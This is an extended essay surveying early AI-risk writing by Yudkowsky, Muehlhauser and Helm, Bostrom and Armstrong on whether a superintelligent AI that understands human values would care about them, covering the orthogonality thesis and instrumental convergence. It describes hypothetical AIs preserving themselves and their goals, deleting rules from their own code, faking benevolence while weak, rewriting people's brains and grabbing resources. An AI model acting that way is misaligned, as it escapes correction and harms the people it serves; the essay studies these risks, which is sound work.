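Yudkowsky's chapter in the same book offers some evidence that the habit is hard to break. Justin Barrett and Frank Keil asked people about God, who they firmly said could be in many places at once. But when the same people retold stories in which God saves someone from drowning, they described a being who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the stories with God replaced by a computer called Uncomp, and were told that its sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They made the same mistake, though less strongly. The experiment shows how people picture a strange mind, which is a reason to distrust their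 first guesses about AI, including frightening ones.

Yudkowsky also describes a subtler form of the error. Old science-fiction magazines showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. If a reader objects that an insect would prefer other insects, the illustrator may reply that an advanced alien would notice that soft skin is nicer and re-engineer itself to like it. Yudkowsky asks why it would want to. An insect that likes hard shells could learn everything about human taste and have no reason to adopt it. The illustrator presents his own preference as something any clever creature would discover. People who expect a superintelligence to discover human morality may be making the same mistake.

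### Yudkowsky's chapter and its critic

The 2008 essay, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, is 38 pages long, and its shortened reprint, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, is 13. The reprint's opening is almost word for word the same as Yudkowsky's (2006) draft, dated 31 August, but leaves out a remark by his father, a physicist, about people who invent their own theories of physics. The newest work the reprint cites is from 2004, and its reference list still describes a book published in 2007 as forthcoming. It also omits the original's later sections, including one on how fast an AI might improve itself.

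The institute warned against predicting what an AI will do from what it can do, a mistake Yudkowsky called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. An example is concluding that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them, without asking whether it would want to bake any. Predictions that AI will wipe out humanity, or cure its diseases, also leave out what the AI would want.

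Treating capability and motive as separate parts of a mind is useful, he writes, but it is a human way of looking at things. He prefers to speak of an optimisation process, which steers the future towards a small target. A passenger whose friend is driving through a strange city can't predict each turn but can predict that they will reach the airport. Dewey's agents have one part for predictions and another for goals, but other machines may not be divided this way. For those machines, knowing human values without caring about them would have to mean predicting what people want and still steering towards something else.

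The chapter also explains that a clever AI would correct its makers' false beliefs, but would correct the goals they gave it only where those goals depended on beliefs. If Charles Babbage had somehow built a true AI before Copernicus, and had understood inference well enough, the AI could have worked out for itself that the Earth goes round the Sun. Similarly, an AI whose goal was people's welfare could find out that communism didn't deliver it, but one whose goal was communism itself would have no reason to reconsider.

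Yudkowsky allows that programmers could perhaps write code that "cares if we have written the wrong code". Programmers call this imaginary instruction DWIM, for Do-What-I-Mean. He writes that it might fail if it meant maximising the programmers' satisfaction with the code, because a superintelligence might then rewrite their brains until they were perfectly satisfied.

The editors printed a reply by Allen, co-author of the Moral Turing Test paper. He compares Yudkowsky's advice to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is correct but useless. He also asks why Yudkowsky ignores everything since 2004, including specific designs for well-behaved machines. The text's age explains the omission but hardly excuses it, since Yudkowsky had published a newer paper in 2011. Allen had first heard the story about the army's tanks more than 25 years earlier, and he calls it apocryphal. This is a little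 unfair, because he doesn't mention that Yudkowsky's own footnote had already said it might be.

Allen also complains that Yudkowsky jumps to a superintelligent AI without explaining how anybody gets there. The longer essay had tried to explain this, in a part that the chapter drops. Allen's best question is whether Bayesian reasoning, if it can discover the orbits of the planets, can also discover how to make an AI nice, and if not, why not. The answer has to be that such reasoning by itself improves only the AI's beliefs, but Yudkowsky never says so plainly, so Allen was right to ask. He doesn't dispute that an AI could know what people want and not care.

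With Wendell Wallach, Allen also accuses Omohundro of the cheesecake fallacy for arguing in the same volume that a rational chess robot would behave like a sociopath fixated on chess. The charge is only half right, because Omohundro does give the robot the motive of playing chess. Allen and Wallach have a better objection when they doubt that antisocial behaviour would serve that motive. By Shulman's inequality, whether it would depends on the robot's chances of getting away with it.

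Allen's last point is that the risks depend on the route. An AI developed from self-driving cars might go wrong differently from one developed from military robots, and a system that reasons explicitly might fail in different ways from a trained network. Yudkowsky had little ground to object, since he and Bostrom had written that the reply to anyone who asks whether AIs will be good or evil should be, "Exactly which AI design are you talking about?" In his own chapter, he examines only one proposal at any length, Hibbard's from 2001.

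## 2012: The Golem Genie in "The Singularity and Machine Ethics"

In the Springer volume, Muehlhauser and Helm tested many more proposals than Yudkowsky had. They imagined that engineers had installed a moral theory in an immensely powerful machine, and asked what the machine would do. Nearly every theory they picked led to a world that hardly anybody would want to live in.

The chapter has two titles. Muehlhauser and Helm (2011) promised an ethics "suitable for navigating the Singularity" in a November abstract titled *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*. The printed abstract refers instead to an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep improving themselves. The institute later reissued the whole chapter as *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*.

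### Why "superoptimizer"

Muehlhauser and Helm begin with the word "intelligence", which they think misleads people about machines. Laypeople surveyed by psychologists describe intelligent people as careful, energetic and socially competent, and seldom dishonest or unreliable. Chinese respondents tend to mention modesty and perseverance, and African respondents stress social skills, but nearly everyone associates intelligence with good traits. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute this partly to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing's other qualities by how we feel about it.

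The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than people, noting that criminals tend to have lower IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that whatever explains this in human brains or societies needn't exist in a machine. Like Yampolskiy and Fox, they equate a machine's intelligence with its ability to achieve its goals, which they call optimization power. They therefore write "machine superoptimizer" where others write "machine superintelligence".

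A superoptimizer that wants paperclips will be very good at making them, but its power gives us no reason to expect it to be honest, or modest enough to decide at some point that it has made enough. Muehlhauser and Helm add that its power doesn't suggest it will be "amenable to moral argument". This is the closest they come to stating the gap between knowing human values and caring about them, because a machine's failure to be moved by an argument is only interesting if the machine can follow the argument.

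Before the chapter was published, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong users for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, and they disagreed about the new term. One promised to give up "superintelligence", and another found the replacement over the top. A third pointed out that a sentence in the draft seemed to imply that renaming a machine would change its behavior. That reader had a point, since a philosopher who believes that great intelligence brings moral insight can believe the same of great optimization power. But the new term does make the belief look like it needs an argument.

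### The genie

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier refuted the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief with a few counterexamples, and every definition proposed since has met counterexamples too. Muehlhauser and Helm see the same pattern in moral theories. If only pleasure matters, you ought to spend the rest of your life plugged into a machine that stimulates pleasure. If you must always keep your promises, you shouldn't stop to save the victim of a car crash when you have promised to meet someone for lunch.

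This is frustrating but harmless for a philosopher. To show how it might become harmful, Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppable genie that promises to return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone happens to tell it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what its master says, for instance by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

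The genie is dangerous because of two properties, which Muehlhauser and Helm also attribute to a superoptimizer. One is superpower, the ability to reshape reality so efficiently that the genie's methods confound human expectations. The other is literalness. The genie "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values", so it violates what people regard as common sense.

Readers of the draft had doubts about the genie. One thought it was forced, because anybody who understood "superoptimizer" wouldn't need the analogy. Another noticed that the draft dropped the genie almost as soon as it introduced it, and that the later examples were all about superintelligence, which is still true of the printed chapter. A third wanted Muehlhauser to say plainly that the genie is neither good nor evil, since readers have their own ideas about genies.

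Readers' ideas about golems also harm the argument, and do more damage. A golem that wears away a dish doesn't know what dishes are for. The story would no longer work if its owner could explain this and the golem could understand. A machine able to outwit all of humanity must understand a great deal about people, including what they use dishes for, so it can't be literal for the same reason the golem is.

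### Pleasure, desires and rules

Muehlhauser and Helm apply what they call the machine superoptimizer test to one moral theory after another. They begin with hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much pleasure as possible. A machine with that goal might fill its part of the universe with tiny digital minds, each repeating one intensely pleasant experience, because they could produce more pleasure from the same energy. In an invented example, if a person living a good life uses 100 watts and produces 10 units of pleasure, while the smallest possible mind uses a hundredth of a watt and produces 1 unit, the same 100 watts could support 10,000 such minds and produce 10,000 units.

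Programmers might try to rule this out by counting only human pleasure. But neuroscientists were coming to think that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. A superoptimizer could alter people's brains to add as much gloss as possible to whatever experience took the fewest resources to provide, such as lying still on the ground. If the goal were to minimise human suffering, the machine could kill everyone painlessly.

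A reader of the draft asked for a citation showing that people object to a universe full of blissful minds. The printed chapter relies on "our intuitive negative reaction", which a convinced hedonist needn't share. Muehlhauser and Helm mention that the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö still defended hedonism. Their test shows what he would have to accept, but it can't show that he is wrong about ethics.

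Nobody wants to lie on the ground forever, but a machine designed to satisfy people's desires might prefer to change those desires. Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons. First, people's preferences are often incoherent. Suppose someone prefers the seaside to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the seaside. Wherever the machine sends her, she will want to be somewhere else unless it changes her preferences. Second, people's desires conflict. If ten chess players all want to win the same tournament, the machine can satisfy at most one of them, but it can satisfy all ten by making them want to lie on the floor instead.

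An obvious objection is that people also want to keep the desires they have. A reader raised it when Muehlhauser used the same example in an FAQ for the institute's website, which he announced on LessWrong in *Singularity FAQ*. Muehlhauser answered that such wishes could not stop a machine with a complete science of the brain. The reader rightly replied that it didn't matter whether people could defend themselves, because a machine with the goal of not thwarting desires would break its own rule by overriding that wish.

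Another commenter gave a better answer, saying that the outcome depends on whose desires the goal refers to. If the machine judges each possible future by the desires of the people living in it, a future full of altered, easily contented people scores very well, even though people today would hate it. If it judges by the desires people had when it was switched on, later changes of mind will never count. The programmers might add a part that keeps reading people's current desires and updating the goal to match. But a machine that can rewrite itself would use today's desires to decide whether to keep this part. If people want parks today and will want theatres tomorrow, keeping the part leads to theatres, which score worse than parks by today's goal, so the machine deletes it. In all three cases the machine can know that people would object, and its behaviour depends on how the goal uses that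 knowledge.

The third answer is less secure than the other two. A goal could include giving people whatever they later come to want, and a machine with that goal would have a reason to keep the part that updates the goal. The commenter considered such a goal and replied that the machine would then look for a permitted way to talk people into wanting something easy.

Rules do no better in the test. They can conflict or fail to cover a case, and even a single rule against harming humans gives no guidance when every action harms someone. Muehlhauser and Helm agree with Yampolskiy and Fox that a superoptimizer would get around any rule outside its goals, as a clever lawyer gets around a law. It could delete the rule from its code or build a new machine without it.

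A rule inside the goals avoids this, but the programmers then have to define "harm" and "human". If they define harm as pain, the machine could alter people so that they feel none. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, the later version of Muehlhauser's questions and answers, compares listing the forbidden actions instead to writing a cake recipe that lists only what to leave out, beginning with avocados and toasters.

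These tests all show how hard it is to put the right goal into words. None of them requires the machine to misunderstand anyone, but the chapter's account of literalness makes it easy to think that they do.

### Two versions of literalness

A footnote in the chapter traces the genie's superpower and literalness to Muehlhauser's 2011 FAQ, which describes literalness similarly but with a different verb. In the FAQ, a superintelligent machine decides by the mechanisms it has, "not the hopes its designers had in mind", and "will act only on precise specifications", whereas the chapter's genie *recognizes* only precise specifications.

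Suppose the makers of the smiling AI gave it only one goal, to increase a count of smiles, and now beg it to make people happy. The machine the FAQ describes would know exactly what they wanted but not care, and would go on pursuing smiles. If the chapter is read literally, the machine it describes would not know what they wanted.

The difference may be partly due to later editing, because the surviving FAQ was last modified in November 2015, after the chapter came out. But the FAQ is still inconsistent. Further down, Muehlhauser says that programmers must define friendliness clearly enough for even a superintelligence to interpret it as they want, which again makes the difficulty sound like one of interpretation.

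Muehlhauser and Helm probably meant what the FAQ says. They write that a superoptimizer needn't have "understanding" in the sense of John Searle (1980), who argued that running a program isn't enough for real understanding. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook to answer questions written in Chinese. The man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, though he understands none of them. A superoptimizer without understanding in Searle's sense could still answer correctly every question about what its makers meant, so for the purposes of the argument it would know their wishes.

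The paper's discussion of rules also suggests that a machine could know human values without caring about them. A lawyer who exploits a loophole usually knows what the legislators intended, and a machine that could circumvent the *intentions* behind its rules would presumably know them too. However, the paper also says that the machine would lack common sense, which it defines as a set of psychological adaptations found in our species. This is true if it means that the machine wouldn't be guided by our common sense, but much less plausible if it means that the machine couldn't work out what common sense would recommend.

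Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had already run together misunderstanding our goals and not caring about them. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a 1984 afterword in which he warns that people who leave the choice of means to their servants may discover too late that the servants have "misinterpreted" their goals. A few sentences later he warns that powerful machines might put their own goals ahead of ours. These are different problems, because a servant can be devoted to you and still misinterpret your goals, or understand them fully and still put his own first.

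Another problem with literalness is that it assumes there is a specification to take literally. In his FAQ, Muehlhauser concedes that many kinds of AI, such as neural networks, have no "slot" for a goal. When a LessWrong reader objected that people make goals and don't predict them, he answered that in many designs nobody can explicitly make them. He was right, but such machines then have no precise wording to take literally. The first half of the FAQ's definition, that the machine decides by the mechanisms it has, covers them better.

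### The tanks again

Muehlhauser and Helm also consider machines that learn morality from examples. Their main evidence against this approach is the story of the army's neural network, which they call a "canonical example". They quote it from a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a professor of industrial engineering.

The chapter's quotation presents the story as history. The blog post *Detecting Tanks* quotes the same passage of the article, in which the Dreyfuses invite readers to consider "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). The chapter's version omits the word "legend" and also differs in the rest of its wording.

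The weather also differs between versions of the story. In the chapter, the tanks were photographed on a sunny day and the empty forest on a cloudy one. Muehlhauser's own FAQ reverses this and gives the researchers exactly 100 photographs of each kind, half of which they keep for testing, though it calls the story a parable.

Nobody seems to have found the network, the photographs or a report by the people who trained it. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *machine learning and unintended consequences* could trace the story back only to the Dreyfuses' article, and noted that someone retelling it in 1998 already thought it might be apocryphal. The blogger who wrote about tanks considered a widely reused set of images as a possible source, but rejected it because of the 1992 version of the story. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, collected many versions and concluded in *The Neural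 Net Tank Urban Legend* that the episode probably never happened. According to a summary of his findings that Mateos (2017) passed on to a mailing list, the versions contradict one another, as versions of urban legends do.

The argument can survive without the story, since networks do sometimes learn the wrong thing from their examples. How much this matters for a superintelligence is a separate question. A reader of the FAQ called the tanks a textbook error in method, and so a poor illustration of a fundamental problem. Muehlhauser replied that nobody had solved it yet, and the reader answered that people solve it routinely, which is how it got into the textbooks. The reader had the stronger argument, since an army can avoid this particular mistake by photographing tanks in all weathers.

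The chapter's other objection to learning from examples is harder to answer. A superoptimizer would create situations unlike any it had met in training, and nobody can collect examples in advance from a world that doesn't exist yet. The same reader pointed out that humans would also be making moral decisions in a world they had never seen. But people could at least decide slowly and change their minds when they saw the results.

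### People who do not know what they want

So far the chapter has relied on philosophers' intuitions. Muehlhauser and Helm wanted firmer ground, and took it from psychology and neuroscience.

In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson and others, men looked at photographs of two women's faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter laid the photographs face down, handed over the chosen one and asked for reasons. Sometimes he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they had chosen it. One said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had actually chosen looked solemn.

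Muehlhauser and Helm compare this with patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Researchers showed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, and he got up and walked away. When they asked him why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, hadn't seen the word. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that we infer our own desires much as we infer other people's, and often get them wrong.

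Muehlhauser and Helm also write that our moral judgments change with the smell of fresh bread, a trace of foul-smelling spray too faint to notice, and whether we feel clean. These are the weakest findings in the chapter. The paper they cite for pleasant smells has a title about task performance and helping, not moral judgment. On disgust, the psychologists Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 studies in 2015 and found a small effect on moral judgment, strongest for tastes and smells. The effect disappeared when Landy and Goodwin allowed for journals' preference for positive results. On cleanliness, the study cited in the chapter found that it made judgments harsher, while a 2008 experiment found that it made them milder. David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated the 2008 experiment with much larger samples in 2014 and found no effect.

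The swapped-photograph experiments have held up much better, and Johansson's group later got similar results with jam and tea. Split-brain research depends on a small number of patients, but it doesn't have the problems of the smell experiments.

The good evidence shows that people can't simply dictate their values to a programmer, but it doesn't show that a machine would have trouble discovering them. In the photograph experiment, the experimenters knew which face each man had preferred, even when he didn't, and used that knowledge to trick him. A superoptimizer could likewise understand our desires better than we do and have no wish to satisfy them.

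Muehlhauser and Helm hope that scientists will be able to extract people's values from their brains. Neuroscientists distinguish a model-free system, which repeats whatever worked before, from a model-based one, which plans towards a goal. The two can disagree, as when a smoker who has resolved to stop reaches for a cigarette anyway. An existing method for inferring people's values treated their inconsistent choices as random errors, but Muehlhauser and Helm suggest treating them as interference from the model-free system.

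Suppose a woman chooses salad six times in ten and cake four times. If the inconsistency is random error, she likes salad only a little better. If brain research showed that all four cake choices came from habit, she might value salad far more than her behaviour suggests. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that such research would be only a preliminary step and wouldn't show how to put the result into a machine, which they list as a separate question.

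"The Singularity and Machine Ethics" recommends value extrapolation, the approach behind coherent extrapolated volition, in a form that takes into account the desires people wish they had. One reason it gives is that better information can make people agree. If Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, they may come to want more similar things.

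As in Yudkowsky's example of the AI and communism, information changes a desire only when that desire depends on a belief. "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" also describes Anthony, a sociopath who reads about the psychology of altruism and wishes that he wanted to help others. He still doesn't want to help them, and he presumably has the wish only because he already cared about something, perhaps being like other people. A superoptimizer that read the same book would learn everything in it, but it wouldn't even have the wish unless its makers had given it some such higher desire.

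One reader of the draft complained that Muehlhauser and Helm spent a long time on the problem and very little on solutions, and another complained that the chapter ended abruptly. The conclusion in the printed version is still only three sentences long. Other readers were delighted. One felt a strange calm on reading the draft, because the institute at last had people who could write a good introduction to the subject.

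### Two outside critics

A one-page reply by the Spanish philosopher Jordi Vallverdú follows the chapter in the Springer volume, edited by Eden and colleagues. Vallverdú likes the word "superoptimizer" but rejects everything the chapter says about ethics. He thinks ethical codes are products of culture with no universal foundation, so nobody will ever discover the "true values". At most, he thinks, people could find a small set of rules that most communities happen to share.

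This objection doesn't apply to Muehlhauser and Helm, who say they take no side on whether morality has foundations. They ask what we would want a machine to do, and people can want things whether or not there are moral truths. Vallverdú's point is a problem for their remedy, though, because people from very different cultures might still want different things however much they learned. Muehlhauser and Helm list this as an open question.

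He also complains that Muehlhauser and Helm ignore the body. He argues that living things have feelings because of the bodies they have, so machines with other bodies and minds will surely have an ethics of their own. He means this as a criticism, but it is a fairly good argument for the chapter's main worry, because if he is right, a superoptimizer could study our feelings indefinitely without coming to share them. His real disagreement with Muehlhauser and Helm is that he thinks every rational being needs emotions, while they allow that a superoptimizer might not be sentient at all.

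The Irish philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher examined the chapter more closely in 2013, setting out its reasoning in numbered steps in two posts on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In the first he praises the genie because it captures the urgency that people worried about AI feel and makes readers doubt their own principles as well as other people's. He then reconstructs the reply that Muehlhauser and Helm attack, that engineers should make the AI want what we want. Danaher asks who "we" are. Because many people have violent or self-destructive goals, he revises the proposal so that engineers give the AI the best available moral values or rules.

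In the second post, on IEET, he gives their answer in two parts. If engineers write a moral theory into the machine, it will follow the theory strictly, with disastrous implications whichever available theory they choose. If engineers let the machine learn morality from cases, it may learn the wrong lessons or meet cases too unlike the ones it learned from.

This summary is fair, and clearer than the original. Danaher's revision also explains why he doubted that the psychological evidence helped. The evidence is about what people want, so it bears on the original proposal but matters less once the question is which moral theory is best. None of his thirteen steps mentions whether the AI understands people. The chapter's argument works equally well whether or not the machine knows our values, which may be why Muehlhauser and Helm could leave that point vague.

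The vagueness causes trouble when Danaher turns to literalness. He says he doesn't know enough about programming to judge it, but he reports a doubt based on the writings of Alexander Kruel, a critic of the institute, that if an AI did bizarre things when it followed its rules, its developers would notice and stop developing it. This objection is strong against a machine that misunderstands its makers, which would make its mistakes in the open while it was still weak, but much less strong against one that understands them and doesn't share their goals. Muehlhauser's FAQ, like the 2010 overview, warns that such a machine might fake benevolence while it was weak. So the chapter would have been easier to defend if its genie had "acted on" precise specifications rather than merely "recognized" them.

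Danaher ends with a question about standards of proof. Philosophers often reject a theory because it fails in one far-fetched case, and people who worry about AI seem to demand that a machine be safe in every physically possible world. He suggests one argument for this demand, that a sufficiently powerful AI might eventually be able to bring about any of those worlds, but leaves the question open.

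A stronger reason is that a maximiser searches for situations instead of meeting them by chance. A moral theory that gives the wrong answer in one situation in a million may be an excellent guide for a person, who will probably never meet that situation. A machine that searches all million for the one with the highest score will choose the bad one if the theory rates it best. But this holds only for a machine that maximises and can bring about what it chooses, and critics like Kruel doubted that anyone would build one.

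## 2012: "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" and the orthogonality thesis

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser's other chapter in the Springer volume, he and Anna Salamon review the evidence that people may well build human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. The last claim requires an explanation of why a superhuman AI wouldn't see what people want and provide it. Muehlhauser and Salamon took much of their explanation from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

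Muehlhauser and Salamon define an agent's intelligence as its capacity to optimise the world efficiently, in many fields, according to its own preferences. This is close to what Muehlhauser and Helm called optimization power, but keeps the word "intelligence". By this definition, an AI that wanted people to be happy could be exactly as intelligent as one that wanted smiles, and comparing them doesn't require deciding whether either takes its instructions literally.

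Muehlhauser and Salamon then list four instrumental goals that almost any advanced AI would have: preserving itself, keeping its final goals as they are (for the same reason as Gandhi), becoming more rational and intelligent, and acquiring resources. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals.

Muehlhauser and Salamon, citing Bostrom, write that making AIs more intelligent will not make them want to change their goals. If so, the smiling AI would still want to keep its goal even if it understood its makers better, so it could know what they value without caring about it.

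Two footnotes limit the claim. Note 20 refers to a few special cases in which an AI might want to change its final goals. Note 22 allows that the claim may be less true of early whole brain emulations, the copies of human brains that Yampolskiy and Fox also treated as an exception. Muehlhauser and Salamon add, however, that Omohundro expects AIs to become optimising agents with a strict division between goals and abilities. The exception for brain emulations is more important than its place in a footnote suggests, because human beings were the only highly intelligent agents anyone had studied, and what they want sometimes changes when they learn something. So the claim is about machines of a particular design, and much depends on whether Omohundro was right that AIs will end up with it.

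### Bostrom's two axes

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent AI could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. A few combinations may be impossible. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

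By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He chose this narrow sense because some philosophers think a rational person must also want sensible things. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. On a Sunday, this man would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be extremely intelligent.

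The thesis is easiest to defend if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Then learning what is right or wrong could not by itself give the smiling AI a new motive. But many philosophers accept motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. If moral judgments are beliefs, this contradicts Hume, and an AI that came to believe the surgery was wrong would have some motive not to perform it.

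Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even then. The AI might want smiles so strongly that its moral beliefs never outweighed that desire. It might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring beliefs of the motivating kind. Or engineers might build a system that has nothing much like human beliefs and desires but still steers the world towards whatever goal they gave it. He replies similarly to the view that there are objective moral facts and that everyone who fully comprehends them must act on them. A machine could be flawless at working out means to its ends but lack some other faculty needed to comprehend those facts.

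All these replies protect the orthogonality thesis, but most of them give up the idea that the AI knows what is right, since an AI without the motivating beliefs, or without the faculty for moral facts, lacks some moral knowledge. Only the reply about overriding desires describes an AI that sees the moral truth and acts against it. This matters less than it may seem, because the gap between knowing and caring concerns what people value or intend. An AI can learn that its makers meant happiness, which is an ordinary fact about them, without making any moral judgment, so internalism does not apply.

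### Hume, Kant and a paperclip-maker

Chalmers had considered the same question in 2010. Most of his advice about giving AIs good values assumed, with Hume, that a system can have any values, however rational it is. He contrasted this with Kant's view that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if rationality increases with intelligence, an intelligence explosion would lead to a morality explosion. According to the LessWrong summary of his article, *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, we would then be less able to constrain the machine's values, but those values would be better.

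Chalmers sympathised more with Hume than with Kant but wasn't certain. He also thought that writers on AI tended to assume a design in which goals are separate from reasoning. Engineers can certainly build limited systems that way, he wrote, but it isn't obvious that all AIs will have this design, or that people do. This doubt weakens the institute's case at least as much as Kant's ethics does, because a reader can share it without believing that reason leads to morality.

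In the discussion under the summary, a commenter who had spent a year at the institute suggested that even a paperclip-maker might converge on a universal morality if it was good enough at philosophy. Someone asked how that would help it produce paperclips. The commenter imagined an AI that believed its creator's claim that paperclips were infinitely valuable, but was unsure what the creator meant. It would work out that the creator wanted to make money, then why, and so on until it was serving the purposes of humanity in general. Another reader answered that evolution "made" people value friendship, and that describing how something came about gives nobody a reason to care about the cause.

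The answer is right about an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, but the commenter's AI begins by doing what it thinks its creator intended it to do. With that motive it could well reason its way to human values, and the interesting question is how it came to have the motive.

### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom in Oxford, tried in 2013 to defend the thesis without settling the argument between Hume and Kant. His *General Purpose Intelligence* sets aside moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. He says that philosophers disagree about what moral realism means and that no experiment can decide it, and he was asking mainly which goals engineers could put into a machine. One of his opponents, A. Kornai, started from Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents.

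Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". An AI that wants to be much less efficient won't remain intelligent for long, and an AI that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't get anything done. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

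Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis by working out what someone who denies it would have to believe. If no efficient machine could have the goal of maximising smiles, then a human society that badly wanted to build one would have to fail, even with a million years and huge resources. So would every attempt to train a machine towards that goal. Armstrong finds such claims extraordinary.

His neatest argument concerns an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Engineers connect it to an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is to produce smiles. This AI asks the oracle about the result of each action it could take, then takes the one that leads to the most smiles. Together they form a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies that such an agent can exist must also deny that anyone can build an oracle, which is hard to defend because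 any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

The argument is persuasive if a machine can answer questions without caring what happens next. A follower of Kant could reply that a mind clever enough to be an oracle would also be moral enough to mislead an AI that was planning surgery on every human face. Armstrong would call this ridiculous, and he points out that people's reactions depend heavily on wording. The claim that all rational beings would follow the same morality sounds plausible, but the claim that all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task sounds much less so. He cites an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

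Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could actually build, not to have proved it. He thinks the thesis is mainly useful to AI designers as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

### A possible machine and a likely one

People often cite the orthogonality thesis when they mean the gap between knowing human values and caring about them. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while the gap concerns one AI that knows what its makers intended and has no motive to do it.

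The thesis helps to show that such an AI is possible. If any level of intelligence can go with a goal like smiles, and a high enough level brings an understanding of people, then some possible AI understands people and wants only smiles. But an AI could know what we want and not care even if the thesis were false. This would happen if, for example, every superintelligence ended up with one of five final goals, none of which had anything to do with human beings. Nor does the thesis show that anyone will build such an AI. If engineers always installed exactly the goal they had in mind, machines that know and don't care would still be possible, but none would be built.

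Bostrom warns in a note that the thesis does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal, including one that respects human beings. He also writes in his conclusion that a machine that values only the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. Support for this engineering claim comes from the complexity of value rather than the thesis, since the decimals of pi have a very short description.

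A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, grants that Bostrom gave good reasons to abandon the idea that AI must behave morally, but calls the step from there to a high chance of hostile AI a "switcheroo". The objection is fair when someone relies on the thesis alone. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more careful conclusion. If agents with most possible final goals would seek power, and intelligence doesn't guarantee a good goal, then nobody about to release an AI should be *extremely* confident that it won't seek power.

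### Why a strange goal could do harm

An AI that counts sand might be dangerous, though it sounds harmless. To explain why, Bostrom adds better technology to the instrumental goals that Muehlhauser and Salamon list. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return, whatever they want from life, because not filing one causes trouble, and they do it without having a drive to. An AI could likewise take control of a power station simply because doing so would help it reach its goal.

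An AI with a modest goal may still keep acquiring resources. Suppose it wants exactly 32 paperclips, and after making them it is 99 per cent sure that all 32 meet the specification. A check that catches nine errors out of ten raises this to 99.9 per cent, and another raises it to 99.99. Each check is worth less than the one before, but an AI with nothing better to do would go on checking, and would acquire more resources to check with. This is a problem for Shulman's idea that people could get an AI to cooperate by meeting its demands, if those are easy to satisfy. The idea could still work, because Bostrom assumes that the AI gives up nothing by making the extra checks. If it had to fight people for the computers, it might settle for 99.99 per cent.

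Bostrom also describes the special cases that Muehlhauser and Salamon mention in their note, in which an agent has reason to change its own goals. If others can see its goals, it might change them to earn trust, as in the kind of bargain that Miller and colleagues later described. It might change them because other agents have preferences about its goals, which it has reason to satisfy or frustrate. It might delete part of a long utility function if storing that part would take more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. Or it might already want to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

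An AI of this last kind could become kinder by studying human beings if its makers had given it a higher desire like that of Anthony the sociopath. Bostrom allows that people's final goals change more freely than this, and gives the example of people who decide to have a child because they expect to love it, although they don't much like children now. He suggests that such people may already value becoming a parent, or that we let our goals drift because we don't know exactly what they are.

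### The argument in six premises

Nobody in the period set out the whole case against trusting an AI that understands us as a numbered argument. Put together from the papers, it goes roughly like this:

1. People will build an AI so capable that they can't stop or correct it. Muehlhauser and Salamon supply the evidence for this in 2012.
2. The abilities that make it so capable don't rule out a final goal that is bad for people. Fox and Shulman argue for this in 2010, and Bostrom gives it a general form in 2012.
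3. The goal its makers install differs seriously from what they want. Yudkowsky's 2011 paper on complex value systems gives the main reason, and Muehlhauser and Helm test particular moral theories in their 2012 chapter.
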